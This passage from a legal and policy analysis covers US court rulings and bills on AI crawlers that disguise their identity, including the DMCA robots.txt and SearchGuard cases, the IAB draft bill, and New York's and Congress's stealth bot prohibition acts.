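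Alsup's reasoning about ownership applies less well to newspapers, which own most of their articles. But they would still have to show that the scraper agreed to their terms, and a bot can open a free article without creating an account or clicking a button. If the bot identifies itself as Chrome, the newspaper doesn't know whom to sue. Reddit nevertheless sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025 for breach of contract, trespass, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, as it mentions in its *Complaint* (2025) in a later case.

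### Robots.txt and the ban on circumvention

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to circumvent a technology that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998 with pirated DVDs and software in mind. It appeals to website owners because a claim depends far more on how the scraper got in than on what it did with the work afterwards. Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

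Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, tried to apply Section 1201 to robots.txt. Its robots.txt files disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot, and it alleged that the bot took its articles anyway. Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the comparison in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*

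Ziff Davis asked to file a stronger complaint, which newly alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, found that obeying the files hindered its work, and reprogrammed the bot to ignore them. Three days after the first ruling, Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2025) refused the request. Stein reasoned that even if all this was true, the file has an effect only when a bot's maker chooses to have the bot obey it.

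Goldman points out that the ruling covers only Section 1201 and leaves open whether ignoring robots.txt could count as trespass or break the anti-hacking law. He found only 17 decisions that mention robots.txt. But he adds that if he were a scraper, he would cite Stein's ruling as a reason to treat the file as legally irrelevant.

### Reddit and Google against SerpApi

Two other suits concern a barrier that does turn bots away. SerpApi, a company of about 42 people, sends Google automated searches that look like ordinary users' searches, and sells the results. Its customers include Perplexity and Nvidia, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar visitors a small test that a normal browser solves without its user noticing and most bots fail. Google alleges that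 SerpApi solved the test once and shared the resulting pass with machines around the world.

Google sued SerpApi in California in December 2025 under Section 1201. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, it complained of crawlers with "fake and constantly changing names", as the publishers do. SerpApi's revenue is a few million dollars. According to Novaknown, the company calculated that damages would come to $7.06 trillion if the $200 minimum were applied to Google's own count of SerpApi's queries.

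On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi. *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (PPC Land, 2026) explains her reasons. Section 1201 protects only barriers around copyrighted works, and many search results contain no copyrighted material, so she permanently dismissed the part of the case that covered those results. For results that do contain copyrighted material, such as pictures that Google licenses, the barrier must operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had not shown that the owners had given it. Google's new complaint named four sources of authority, including its licence from Reddit, but the judge rejected all four on 9 November. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not rule SerpApi's scraping lawful. She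 gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again, or the case would end permanently.

Reddit has done better in New York. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, Perplexity and two other scraping companies over Reddit posts taken from Google's results. Reddit alleged that Perplexity's citations of its site increased forty-fold after Reddit told Perplexity to stop. On 31 July 2026 the court let most of the Section 1201 claims against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The two companies had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any person can read. The court disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut to everyone else. It also found that Perplexity itself might be liable for circumvention because it set up and ran the searches. The court accepted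 as plausible that SerpApi's tool had cost Reddit a licence fee from Perplexity.

The two courts disagree about what is enough to show authority. The New York court accepted Reddit's agreements with its users and with Google for now, while Gonzalez Rogers found that the Reddit licence did not show that the posts' owners had authorised SearchGuard. A newspaper that puts a barrier in front of its own articles avoids this problem because it owns the copyright. Both courts accepted that disguising automated requests as human ones can count as circumvention. In theory, a publisher with a working bot barrier therefore has a better claim than either Google or Ziff Davis.

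However, both courts decided only whether the complaints could go forward, and neither has tested the facts at trial. Publishers also have to pay for a barrier and then find out who got past it. Reddit could name Perplexity partly because SerpApi advertised the company as a client. The rulings came in July 2026, months after publishers had turned to legislators.

### Copyright and fair use

Copyright seems the most natural claim for publishers to bring, because AI companies copy articles that the publishers own. AI companies answer that their copying is fair use, the doctrine that lets a reviewer quote from a book without permission. OpenAI and Microsoft both relied on this defense when the New York Times sued them.

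Two rulings in June 2025 show how unsettled the question was, as MediaPost explains in *IAB Unveils Draft Bill Aimed At AI Scraping*. Alsup, the judge in X's case, found that Anthropic made fair use of books it had bought and scanned to train Claude, but not of the millions it had downloaded from pirate collections. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books. In the same courthouse, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta over training its Llama model on downloaded books, but said that copying works to train such models would probably be illegal in most cases. Neither case dealt with retrieval.

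Publishers tried to get around fair use by suing for unjust enrichment, a state-law claim to recover a benefit that someone else unfairly gained at the plaintiff's expense. In his ruling of 15 December, Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim because it protected rights essentially "equivalent" to those in the Copyright Act, as Loeb & Loeb put it in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). Reddit lost its unjust enrichment claim against SerpApi for the same reason. So a publisher that sues over copying usually has to rely on copyright law, where it faces the fair use defense.

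### The advertising industry's draft bill

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body of more than 700 media, advertising and technology companies, published a draft on 2 February 2026 proposing that Congress write unjust enrichment into federal law. IAB (2026) argued that publishers could not wait for the Supreme Court to settle disagreements between lower courts, because few publishers funded by advertising would be left by then.

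IAB's draft *AI Accountability for Publishers Act* (2026) would make a company liable for using a bot to exploit a site's copyrighted content without "express, prior consent". This would apply if the content went into building or running a generative AI system, if the system produced a summary or other substitute, or if the use broke the site's terms. An AI company could not avoid liability by hiring a scraper, because the draft also covers anyone who "causes a third party to deploy a bot". Following machine-readable licence terms on the site could count as consent, but a clause in general terms of service would not.

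The publisher could recover the value of the content or its lost profits, whichever was greater, plus its legal costs and the other side's profits. The draft exempts individual users of AI products and some non-commercial academic research.

Bot identity matters only when damages are set. A company that is already liable would pay triple damages if it fails to disclose its bot's identity and purpose accurately, ignores robots.txt, or "conflates" a search bot with a scraping bot. Digiday's *WTF is the IAB's AI Accountability for Publishers Act* calls it a safe assumption that the last condition targets Google. AdExchanger's *IAB CEO David Cohen* notes that Google is itself an IAB member.

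A disclosure duty would work differently. Suppose that Example AI, the invented company that runs ExampleBot, fetches an article and trains a model on it:

| What Example AI does | Under the IAB draft | Under a disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its real name and purpose but has no permission | Liable, and for triple damages if robots.txt disallowed the bot | Complies |
| Poses as Chrome and has no permission | Liable for triple damages | In breach |
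| Has a licence but poses as Chrome | Not liable | In breach |

Michael Hahn, the IAB's general counsel, told Digiday that the advantage of unjust enrichment is that it has no fair use defence. But the draft also explicitly overrides the fair use section of the Copyright Act. MediaPost found it unclear why a law about unjust enrichment would need to do that. Hahn replied that the bill would supersede the Copyright Act wherever the two were inconsistent. Congress can do this because preemption restricts the states, not Congress. But the override effectively makes the draft a copyright bill, and legislators who voted for it would be settling the fair use question that AI companies were fighting in court in the publishers' favour.

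Two lawyers who spoke to Digiday doubted that the IAB's draft bill would get far. Aaron Rubin of Gunderson Dettmer pointed out that few bills reach the president and that the mood in Washington favoured less regulation of AI. Paul Ragusa of Baker Botts expected the technology industry to object most to losing fair use. The IAB sent its draft to congressional staff and, as Axios reported in *Ad lobby seeks law to protect publishers from AI scraping*, planned to look for a sponsor. Rubin thought the IAB could also seek laws state by state, though this would create a patchwork.

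### The case for asking only for disclosure

A disclosure duty doesn't settle whether training on news articles is fair use. A publisher can still refuse a bot that identifies itself if the courts decide that it is, and can use its server logs to identify whom to sue if they decide that it isn't. TollBit recommends disclosure as a rule that could work in any country "without relitigating copyright". It says the IAB's chief executive, David Cohen, has also called for this kind of regulation.

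A state disclosure law might also be more likely to survive preemption than the claims that Ziff Davis and Reddit lost. Those claims depended on copying, whereas a bot that gives a false name violates a disclosure requirement regardless of what it copies. No court had ruled on that argument when the campaign began.

A disclosure law would require little of operators whose bots already identify themselves. Others would have to put a name in the user-agent string, which TollBit calls "a trivial technical task". They would also lose access to pages, because many sites refuse visitors that use AI bots' names, as Chen, Chen and Karray found. Publishers intend that loss, which is a reason to expect more resistance than the technical change alone would provoke.

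The third argument is political. Legislators who disagree about copyright, or about how strictly to regulate AI, might still agree that a bot shouldn't pretend to be a person. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, which wrote the federal disclosure bill, compared the issue to "hygiene [and] vegetables" in an interview with AdExchanger, meaning that it is dull but necessary. One Democrat and two Republicans introduced that bill in the House in July 2026. Sponsorship from both parties is not unique to disclosure, though, and it does not mean that most of Congress supports a bill. A year earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed a right to sue over the misuse of personal data and copyrighted works, including in AI training, as AdExchanger reported in *Sorry LLMs, Congress Might Make It A Whole Lot Harder To Train*.

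### What disclosure leaves undone

Requiring a bot to identify itself does not require it to leave a site. A disclosure duty would not have changed the result of Ziff Davis's claim over robots.txt, because GPTBot already identified itself when it visited the publisher's sites. Ziff Davis had told the bot to stay out and still lost the claim.

A disclosure law would, however, make it much easier for publishers to block AI bots. They could use a simple filter that refuses requests from bots by name, because giving a false name to get past it would be illegal. This only helps publishers that go beyond robots.txt and refuse the requests, and only against operators that fear the law.

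Disclosure does not itself pay publishers. News/Media Alliance quotes Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, accusing AI companies of using disguised bots to "steal original journalism", yet Lynch calls the federal bill only "a practical step". To get paid, publishers would have to block the bots and then bargain, and an AI company may prefer to do without the articles or to find the same facts at a site that lets it in. If the company used another site, the IAB draft would have given the publisher a claim for money only if the publisher also owned that site.

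Large publishers with hard-to-replace material would probably gain most from such bargaining. A local paper could block the same bots and receive no offer. A disclosure duty also wouldn't cover articles that AI companies have already collected, so publishers still depend on the copyright suits for those.

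## The New York bill, April to December 2026

New York's legislature was the first in the United States to pass a bill against undeclared bots on news sites. Michael Gianaris, the deputy majority leader of the state Senate, introduced the New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 16 April 2026. It would require any crawler that visits a news site to disclose who runs it and what the content could be used for. Both houses had passed it by 5 June, but Governor Kathy Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed it by early December.

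### From introduction to passage

The News/Media Alliance and the New York News Publishers Association led the effort to draft and promote the bill, according to FeedBagel's *New York Senate Passes First-of-its-Kind Bill Requiring Bot Transparency for News Sites*, a repost of the Alliance's own announcement.

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), as Gianaris introduced it, let publishers sue for their actual loss or $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus lawyers' fees. On 8 May the Assembly received a companion bill at the request of Steven Otis, who chairs its science and technology committee. That bill, the New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), left out the publishers' right to sue, gave enforcement to the state attorney general, and protected television and radio as well as print and digital publications.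 The Senate amended its bill on 12 May, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy's *S 9934* (2026), after which the two texts matched.

A Senate committee approved the bill by 6 votes to 1 on 21 May (PPC Land, 2026). The full Senate passed it by 60 votes to 1 on 2 June, with one senator absent and one excused (New York State Senate, 2026). The Assembly passed it on 5 June.

Organised opposition came late. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, wrote to the Assembly's leaders on 4 June, two days after the Senate voted. Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* (2026) reported that, according to state filings, the publishers' and broadcasters' associations had lobbied for the bill, while technology and business groups had yet to disclose a position. The 60–1 vote is therefore weak evidence of how the bill would have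 fared against a determined industry campaign.

### The sites and software it covers

The duty applies when a crawler visits a "covered news source". Under the New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) as amended, a publication or broadcaster must meet four tests to qualify:

- It informs the public in a way comparable to newspapers, broadcasters or magazines.
- It spends substantial labour, skill and money on producing content, including original material based on work such as interviews and research.
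- It publishes or updates content at least once a month and has a process for correcting errors.
- At least 1,000 people in New York read, watch, listen to or subscribe to it each month.

Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) point out in *Web Scraping Digest* that the publication need not be based in New York. A London newspaper with 1,000 regular readers in the state would probably qualify. According to PPC Land, a local news blog with a modest New York readership would also qualify. But a blog could fail the second test if its owner spends little on it, or the third if it has no way of correcting errors.

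A crawler's operator would find some of these tests hard to check, since outsiders seldom know how many New Yorkers read a site. The operator could therefore break the law without knowing that a site is covered, as NetChoice (2026) complains. The safest course would be to disclose everywhere, so a New York law might bring some disclosure to websites that have nothing to do with news or New York.

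The bill defines a crawler as software that "retrieves, scans, indexes, scrapes or otherwise accesses a website". NetChoice objects that this covers search indexing, price comparison, security scanning and the software that generates link previews, none of which need involve AI training. Read literally, the definition also covers a subscriber's copy of Chrome, because it does not mention automation and its examples include a "client" and a "user agent", both ordinary technical terms for a web browser. A court would probably resist that reading, given the bill's title and purpose, but the drafters could have prevented it by adding the word "automated".

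The bill's prohibition applies to "operators", who can be individuals or businesses, with no exemption for non-profits. The April version also covered government agencies, which no longer seem to be included. NetChoice adds that the bill does not settle who is responsible for an AI agent acting on a customer's instructions. The operator could be the company that built the agent or the customer who sent it to the site.

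The definition of an operator includes a company's affiliates, subsidiaries and owners, but does not mention its customers. If a third-party scraper poses as Chrome, collects a newspaper's articles and sells them to an AI company, the scraper may have broken the law, but the AI company probably has not, unless a court finds that it deployed the crawler itself. The advertising industry's draft bill avoided this gap by covering anyone who causes a third party to deploy a bot.

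### The two disclosures

The first disclosure goes in the user-agent string, which must accurately give the name of the software, its version and the company behind it. A string containing "ExampleBot/1.0; operated by Example AI" would comply. It is less clear whether a string complies if it gives only the bot's name and a link to an explanatory page, as one of OpenAI's does.

The second disclosure is the crawler's "specific nature and purpose", including all the uses to which the content could be put. Martinez and colleagues warn that it may be technically impossible to fit all the required information into a user-agent string. That worry seems overstated, because the bill requires only the name, version and company to appear there. The operator can disclose the purposes separately, "in a format that the journalism provider can access". ExampleBot might, for instance, send an extra line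 with each request:

```
Purpose:     model training; search indexing; answering users' questions
```

The bill does not include a standard line of this kind, and a publisher's server would have to be programmed to look for it. Example AI might prefer to list the purposes on a web page and link to it from the string. However, the crawler must make the disclosure "at the time access is requested", and a court would have to decide whether a link meets that requirement.

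The bill does not give any agency the power to write rules, although PPC Land expects debate over the format during rulemaking. A surveillance pricing bill passed in the same session does give the attorney general that power, according to Clark Hill's *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026). Operators would probably have to wait for the first court cases or a legislative amendment to settle the format.

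The format is a smaller problem than the requirement to list every way the content could be used. NetChoice calls this requirement unworkable at scale and says it has no precedent in industry practice. The list would be short for a bot with one purpose, but Common Crawl gives its collections away and can't know what everyone will do with them. It could declare "any use", which might satisfy the bill, but a publisher would learn almost nothing from that.

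A scraper could also comply without naming its customers, though it would have to disclose how the articles might be used, for example by AI developers for training.

### The harm condition

Failing to make either disclosure turns a crawler into a "stealth crawler". That alone does not break the law. The operator must also deploy it in a way that would damage, impair or burden the site's operation, or do the news source economic harm in some other way. The two conditions combine like this:

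| What ExampleBot does on a covered site | Is it a stealth crawler? | Is there a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes both disclosures, ignores robots.txt and slows the site down | No | No |
| Gives its name but not its purposes, and slows the site down | Yes | Yes |
| Poses as Chrome and slows the site down | Yes | Yes |
| Poses as Chrome and copies one article without noticeable strain | Yes | Depends on what counts as a burden or economic harm |

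Publishers who want licence fees have most at stake in the last case. They could argue that the copy cost them a fee, though they would have to explain why the AI company would otherwise have paid. TV Technology's *New York Cracks Down on AI Bots* mentions another possible harm, that bot visits can devalue the traffic figures news sites use to sell advertising. The bill does not define economic harm, so publishers could make either argument.

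"Burden" has no minimum either. Every request uses a little of a server's capacity, so the state could argue that all crawling burdens a site. If a court accepted that, hiding a crawler's identity would almost always be illegal. A court might instead require signs of real strain, as Judge Alsup did when he dismissed X's trespass claim against Bright Data.

Under another clause, once a court is satisfied that an operator has violated the law, the state does not have to prove that "any person has been injured". NetChoice takes this to mean that economic harm requires no proof of actual injury. But the two provisions may be compatible, because the prohibition covers crawling that *would* burden or harm a news source. On this reading, the state would have to show that this kind of crawling tends to do harm, but not that any publisher had lost money. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill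 offers no guidance on how the attorney general should decide which crawling is harmful.

### Penalties and subpoenas

Under the version that passed, only the attorney general may sue. Some of the bill's supporters got this wrong. News/Media Alliance's *First in the Nation Legislation* quotes Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, as saying the bill "creates a meaningful private right of action" for publishers, and TV Technology repeated the statement. Kennedy's description fits the April version, which the legislature replaced before either house voted.

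The attorney general could ask a court to stop an operator that has broken the law or is about to, and could seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 per day for each violation. Suppose Example AI runs an undeclared crawler on one newspaper's site for 30 days, and a court finds that it harmed the paper. If the court counts one violation a day, Example AI could owe up to $450,000 (30 × $15,000). If the crawler visited ten newspapers and the court counted each one separately, the maximum would be $4.5 million. Counting each crawl would raise it further. Martinez and colleagues say the bill leaves unclear how to count violations.

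Even the lowest of these maximums, $450,000, could hurt a scraping company. A scraper would have to sell 20 million pages to take in that much at $22.50 per 1,000 pages, the highest price TollBit found. The same penalty would be a small expense for one of the largest AI developers. The bill also provides no compensation for publishers, so a newspaper could help the state win a case and still recover none of its lost licence fees.

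Publishers would, however, get a way to find out who runs a crawler. A newspaper that found suspicious requests in its server logs could ask the clerk of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, for a subpoena without first filing a lawsuit. The clerk would have to sign it within a reasonable time. The newspaper would then deliver it to the company that provided the connection, which would have to preserve relevant evidence and disclose any information it had that could identify the operator.

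This may not identify the operator. If a scraper rents connections through several intermediaries, the network company may know it only as another reseller's customer. The bill also defines a service provider as a company that transmits or routes material, or provides connections, without changing the content. An internet access company clearly fits that definition, but a company that rents out servers might dispute it.

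NetChoice objects that a publisher could get a subpoena without offering evidence and before a judge had considered the merits. Martinez and colleagues see some judicial oversight in the process, but they find no apparent limit on what the publisher may do with the operator's name. The publisher could send the operator a demand to stop, or sue under another law. Getting the name may matter more to publishers than the penalties, because otherwise they have nobody to name in a copyright or contract claim over an undeclared bot.

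### The governor's decision

Bloomberg Government reported in a June headline that New York "Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites", but explained in the article that the bill needed Hochul's approval. She had still not signed it on 13 October, when Martinez and colleagues published their analysis.

That delay was normal. The legislature passed more than 750 bills in the 2026 session (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*), and the governor calls bills up in batches. Clark Hill had predicted that Hochul would probably not act on the crawler bill until after the November election. By 23 November, she had finished a batch of 61 bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark 2026, *Full list*). It is not clear whether the crawler bill was among them. The publishers would very likely have announced a signature, since it would have given them their first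 disclosure law, so the apparent lack of an announcement is better evidence against a signature than against a veto.

If the bill is still pending, Hochul will probably decide on it soon. In 2025 she acted on all but one of the year's 856 bills before the end of December, according to City & State's *Hochul's year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025).

Hochul could also sign the bill in return for a promise from legislators to pass agreed changes, known in New York as "chapter amendments", the following year. Clark counted at least five such deals in the November batch, and Clark Hill thought the crawler bill likely to change before Hochul signed it. Clark Hill also said these amendments used to be mostly minor corrections but have become more substantial. Such a deal could settle what counts as a purpose or a violation, or narrow the definition of a crawler.

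The law would take effect 90 days after enactment, so if Hochul signed it on 31 December, operators would have until 31 March 2027 to comply. Clark Hill incorrectly gives the period as 180 days.

Opposition to the bill extends beyond the technology industry. In August the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and other civil society organisations urged Hochul to reject it (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject*).

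Hochul's recent decisions on AI have been mixed. On 20 November, she vetoed a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users that their answers might be inaccurate (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). The legislature had passed it almost unanimously. Hochul called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and thought it might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic and expressive material. Opponents of the crawler bill also say it is too broad. But the two bills raise different free-speech questions, because the crawler bill concerns what an operator tells a website about its software, whereas the vetoed bill would have put a warning in front of every user.

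A few days after that veto, Hochul signed a five-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots and promised to discuss AI regulation in her next annual address to the legislature, according to *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026). The veto shows that Hochul may reject a bill with near-unanimous support in the legislature, but it doesn't predict what she will do with this bill.

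### Other states and federal preemption

Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have had proposals similar to New York's. If Bloomberg Government was right in early June that New York was set to be the first state with such a rule, none of these proposals had become law by then.

PPC Land suggests that other states could use New York's text as a model. If they copied it closely, an operator could comply in all of them with one user-agent string and one list of purposes. But if each state chose its own format, the operator would have to work out which rules applied to each site its crawler visited, or send every state's disclosures to every site. NetChoice already argues that a special New York requirement would undermine the common standard for user-agent strings.

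Congress could also override such laws. In March 2026 the White House asked it to preempt state regulation of AI, but the policy framework containing that request did not specifically address web crawling. Whether a preemption law would override New York's bill would depend on the law's wording, because the bill regulates all crawlers that visit news sites, not just those run by AI companies.

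## The bill in Congress, July to December 2026

The federal bill against undeclared bots would apply much more broadly than New York's. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9915, would cover the whole United States and, as TollBit (2026) points out, every type of website, so operators would not have to work out which sites count as news. Laurel Lee introduced the bill on 23 July with Gus Bilirakis, a fellow Florida Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to the official House record. Two senators introduced a bill with the same title in November.

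### Two prohibitions

Nowhere does the House bill simply tell bots to identify themselves. It forbids two kinds of conduct, and either one is a violation.

The bill calls a bot a stealth bot if it does not disclose its identity and purpose before using a site. One of its prohibitions bars anyone from deploying a stealth bot, directing one, or causing one to be deployed in a way "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" a website's technical or commercial operation.

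The other, the disguise clause, forbids anyone to intentionally make a bot look like a human user "for use in connection with a generative AI model or service". Generative AI means AI that can produce content such as text, code or pictures.

The government would have to prove different things under each clause:

| | Burden clause | Disguise clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the bot did | Failed to disclose its identity or purpose | Posed as a human |
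| Intent to conceal | Not needed | Needed |
| Likely harm to a website | Needed | Not needed |
| Connection with generative AI | Not needed | Needed |

The scope of the burden clause depends largely on the word "commercial". A newspaper could argue that an AI company burdens its commercial operation by taking articles without paying, even if the server never slows down. If the courts agreed, nearly every undeclared AI scraper on a newspaper's site would break the clause. A scraper's lawyers would reply that the clause is about the manner of access, such as the speed and number of requests, and that a lost licence fee results from what someone does with the article later. On that reading, a scraper that fetched articles slowly would not break the clause. The newspaper could answer that using a false name is part of the manner of access, and that the false name got the scraper past a block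 that might have made the scraper's customer pay. The bill defines neither "burden" nor "commercial operation", so the courts would have to choose between these readings.

The words "cause to be deployed" fill a gap in the New York bill. An AI company that hired a scraper to fetch articles could be liable along with the scraper. A company that bought articles the scraper had already collected would be harder to hold liable, because the bot had run before the company was involved.

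Google runs a great many bots itself, but the bill's disguise clause might also have helped it against SerpApi, which it accuses of disguising automated searches. The connection with generative AI is plausible, since Perplexity is a SerpApi customer. The government would not have to show that copyright owners had authorised Google's barrier, the point on which Google has now lost twice.

Scrapers might get around the disguise clause, because it covers bots that pose as people but not bots that pose as other bots. A scraper that now sends Chrome's user-agent string could instead send an unfamiliar name, such as PageTool/1.0. Most sites would probably still let it in, since Chen, Chen and Karray found that sites refused an unknown bot's name far less often than the names of AI bots. PageTool would still be a stealth bot if it did not disclose its purpose, but the government would then have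 to prove a likely burden.

### How supporters describe the bill

Most supporters describe a simpler and broader law than the bill itself. News/Media Alliance said in July that the bill would require AI stealth crawlers "to disclose their identity and purpose". TollBit summarised it as a ban on running stealth bots. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) quoted Ashley Irwin, president of the Society of Composers & Lyricists, praising the bill's "clear identification and transparency standards for AI crawlers".

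The bill's clauses would not prohibit a commuter from running a bot that checks a railway's timetable ten times a day without sending a user-agent string, because ten requests are unlikely to burden the railway and the bot has nothing to do with generative AI. The commuter would be breaking the law by TollBit's summary of the bill, because the bot is a stealth bot.

In another respect, the bill is broader than some summaries of it. Ripon Advance's *Lee’s bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* describes stealth bots as crawlers or AI scrapers that "intentionally hide their true identity" or impersonate people to harvest data without permission. The bill's definition requires neither intent nor a lack of permission. If an operator forgot to state its bot's purpose, the bot would be a stealth bot even on a site whose owner had agreed to the crawl.

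News/Media Alliance's campaign page is more exact and lists disguising bots as human users for generative AI as a separate prohibition. But the page uses the term "AI bots", while the bill's clause uses only "the bot".

The short version may still fairly describe how the law would work in practice. A cautious company would disclose everywhere, because it can't know in advance what a court will call a burden, and a bot that makes every disclosure can't break the burden clause. The difference matters more for operators that risk not disclosing. One undeclared visit in a publisher's logs would not be enough to establish a violation, because the government would still need evidence of a likely burden, or would have to find out who ran the bot and connect it with generative AI.

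### What makes a bot a stealth bot

The bill defines a bot almost exactly as New York's does, as software that scrapes, indexes or otherwise accesses a website. Its examples include crawlers, fetchers, clients, user agents and AI agents. Read literally, this definition, like New York's, covers a person's copy of Chrome. Chrome does not send websites information about what its user intends to do with a page, which would make it a stealth bot. Using it with an ad blocker might even count as burdening the site's commercial operation. A court is unlikely to fine someone for this, but the definition does not rule it out.

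Under the bill, a stealth bot is one that fails to identify itself, "including through a valid and accurate user-agent string", or fails to disclose its "specific nature and purpose", including any proposed use of the page's content. The bill's examples of such uses include search indexing, training, fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) and retrieval. The bot must make both disclosures when it requests access, in a format that the website's operator can access.

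The federal bill does not make clear whether a bot's "identity" includes the company behind it. The New York bill expressly requires the company's name in the user-agent string, but the federal bill requires only that the bot identify itself accurately. A scraper's operator could argue that PageTool/1.0 is accurate because that is the software's name, even though it would not tell a publisher whom to invoice. The FTC could reasonably reply that a name nobody can trace is not an identity, but a few more words in the bill would have settled the question.

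A bot that gives its name might still violate the bill because of the phrase "any proposed use". If OpenAI or Anthropic declared only that its bot was answering a user's question, the company might have left out a use it had planned from the start, namely the reuse of stored pages that Chen, Canini and colleagues found.

The bill doesn't set a format for the disclosure and denies the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), its main enforcer, the power to make regulations. As in New York, operators would have to wait for court cases or an amendment to learn what disclosure is enough. An industry standard could help, though a court would not have to accept it.

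### Who could sue

The FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, could ask a court to stop an operator or impose a civil penalty of up to $53,000 for each violation. The maximum would rise with inflation every year.

States could also sue on behalf of residents harmed or threatened by a violation, seeking a court order, damages or restitution. The bill counts the District of Columbia, the territories and every federally recognised Indian tribe as states, so hundreds of governments could bring cases. Florida, for example, could try to recover money for the Tampa Bay Times, which New York's attorney general could not do for a newspaper under New York's bill. Florida would have to prove the loss, however, and publishers have had trouble measuring what undeclared bots cost them.

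A state would have to notify the FTC of its lawsuit, beforehand if feasible, and the FTC could join the case or appeal. While a federal case against an operator was under way, no state could sue that operator under the Act over the same violation. The provisions on state lawsuits refer to violations of regulations made under the bill, even though it does not authorise the FTC to make any. The drafters probably took this wording from another law.

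The Act would give publishers no right to sue and no equivalent of the New York bill's subpoena for finding out who runs a crawler. A newspaper with suspicious requests in its logs would have to persuade the FTC or a state to investigate. It could still sue under other laws, because the bill leaves all other federal and state rights, limitations and remedies unchanged. Those limitations include fair use, so truthfully declaring "training" as its purpose would neither give an operator permission to train on the articles nor remove its fair use defence.

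The Alliance presents the bill as an attempt to set one standard for the whole country (Stan, 2026, *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*), but the bill leaves other laws intact, which makes this campaign aim harder to achieve. If New York's bill also became law, a bot visiting a newspaper would have to comply with both, and its identifying string would need the version and company name that only New York's bill requires. States could also add further requirements.

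The government would have six years from a violation to sue. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, so if the president signed it on 31 December 2026, operators would have until 29 June 2027 to comply.

### Five bots under the bill

The two clauses treat some bots quite differently from what the campaign's talk of "bad bots" might lead one to expect:

| Bot | Stealth bot? | Burden clause | Disguise clause |
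|---|---|---|---|
| A training crawler that declares its name and purpose, ignores robots.txt and slows the site | No | No violation | No violation |
| A scraper that poses as Chrome and sells articles to AI developers | Yes | Violation if a burden is likely | Violation |
| A user's AI agent that sends Chrome's string | Yes | Probably no violation from one visit | Depends on intent |
| A reporter's script that poses as Chrome to check prices | Yes | Probably no violation | No violation unless generative AI is involved |
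| An archive's crawler that gives its name but not its purpose | Yes | Violation if a burden is likely | No violation |

A training crawler that discloses its name and purpose does not violate the Act, however much trouble it causes. Suppose Example AI's ExampleBot gives its name, states that it collects text for training, and downloads a newspaper's whole archive against the paper's wishes. The newspaper can block ExampleBot by name, but the FTC has no case under the Act. If ExampleBot only links to a page explaining its purpose, however, a court might not accept the link as disclosure, as under New York's bill. ExampleBot would then be a stealth bot, and the load on the server could make the crawl illegal.

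The scraper is the bot the publishers had in mind. If it intentionally poses as Chrome and collects articles for AI developers, it breaks the disguise clause with its first request. The link to AI is hard to prove, because scraping companies also have customers outside AI and a server log does not show which customer wanted an article. The FTC might need the scraper's sales records. If the FTC could not find a link with generative AI, it would have to prove a likely burden instead.

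An AI agent working in a reader's own browser is a harder case. The reader might ask it to compare three newspapers' subscription prices. The bill lists AI agents among its examples of bots, and the connection with generative AI is obvious, but it is less clear whether anyone intended to make the agent look human. Its maker could say that the user-agent string is accurate because the browser is Chrome. The FTC could answer that the maker knew websites would take the agent for a person and chose not to label it. The bill also doesn't settle whether the reader or the maker would be responsible. All six agents in *Whose Agent Are You?* sent a browser's user-agent string, so a strict reading of the bill would affect products that many people already use.

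Brown (2026) observes in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* that journalists use automated tools to investigate websites without tipping off their subjects. Suppose a reporter's script poses as Chrome to record a retailer's prices once an hour. That would not strain the server, and any sales the retailer lost would result from the published story, not from how the script used the site. The reporter would be at greater legal risk if a chatbot sorted the results, because the script might then be "for use in connection with" generative AI. The bill could therefore restrict reporters at newspapers that want it to protect their articles.

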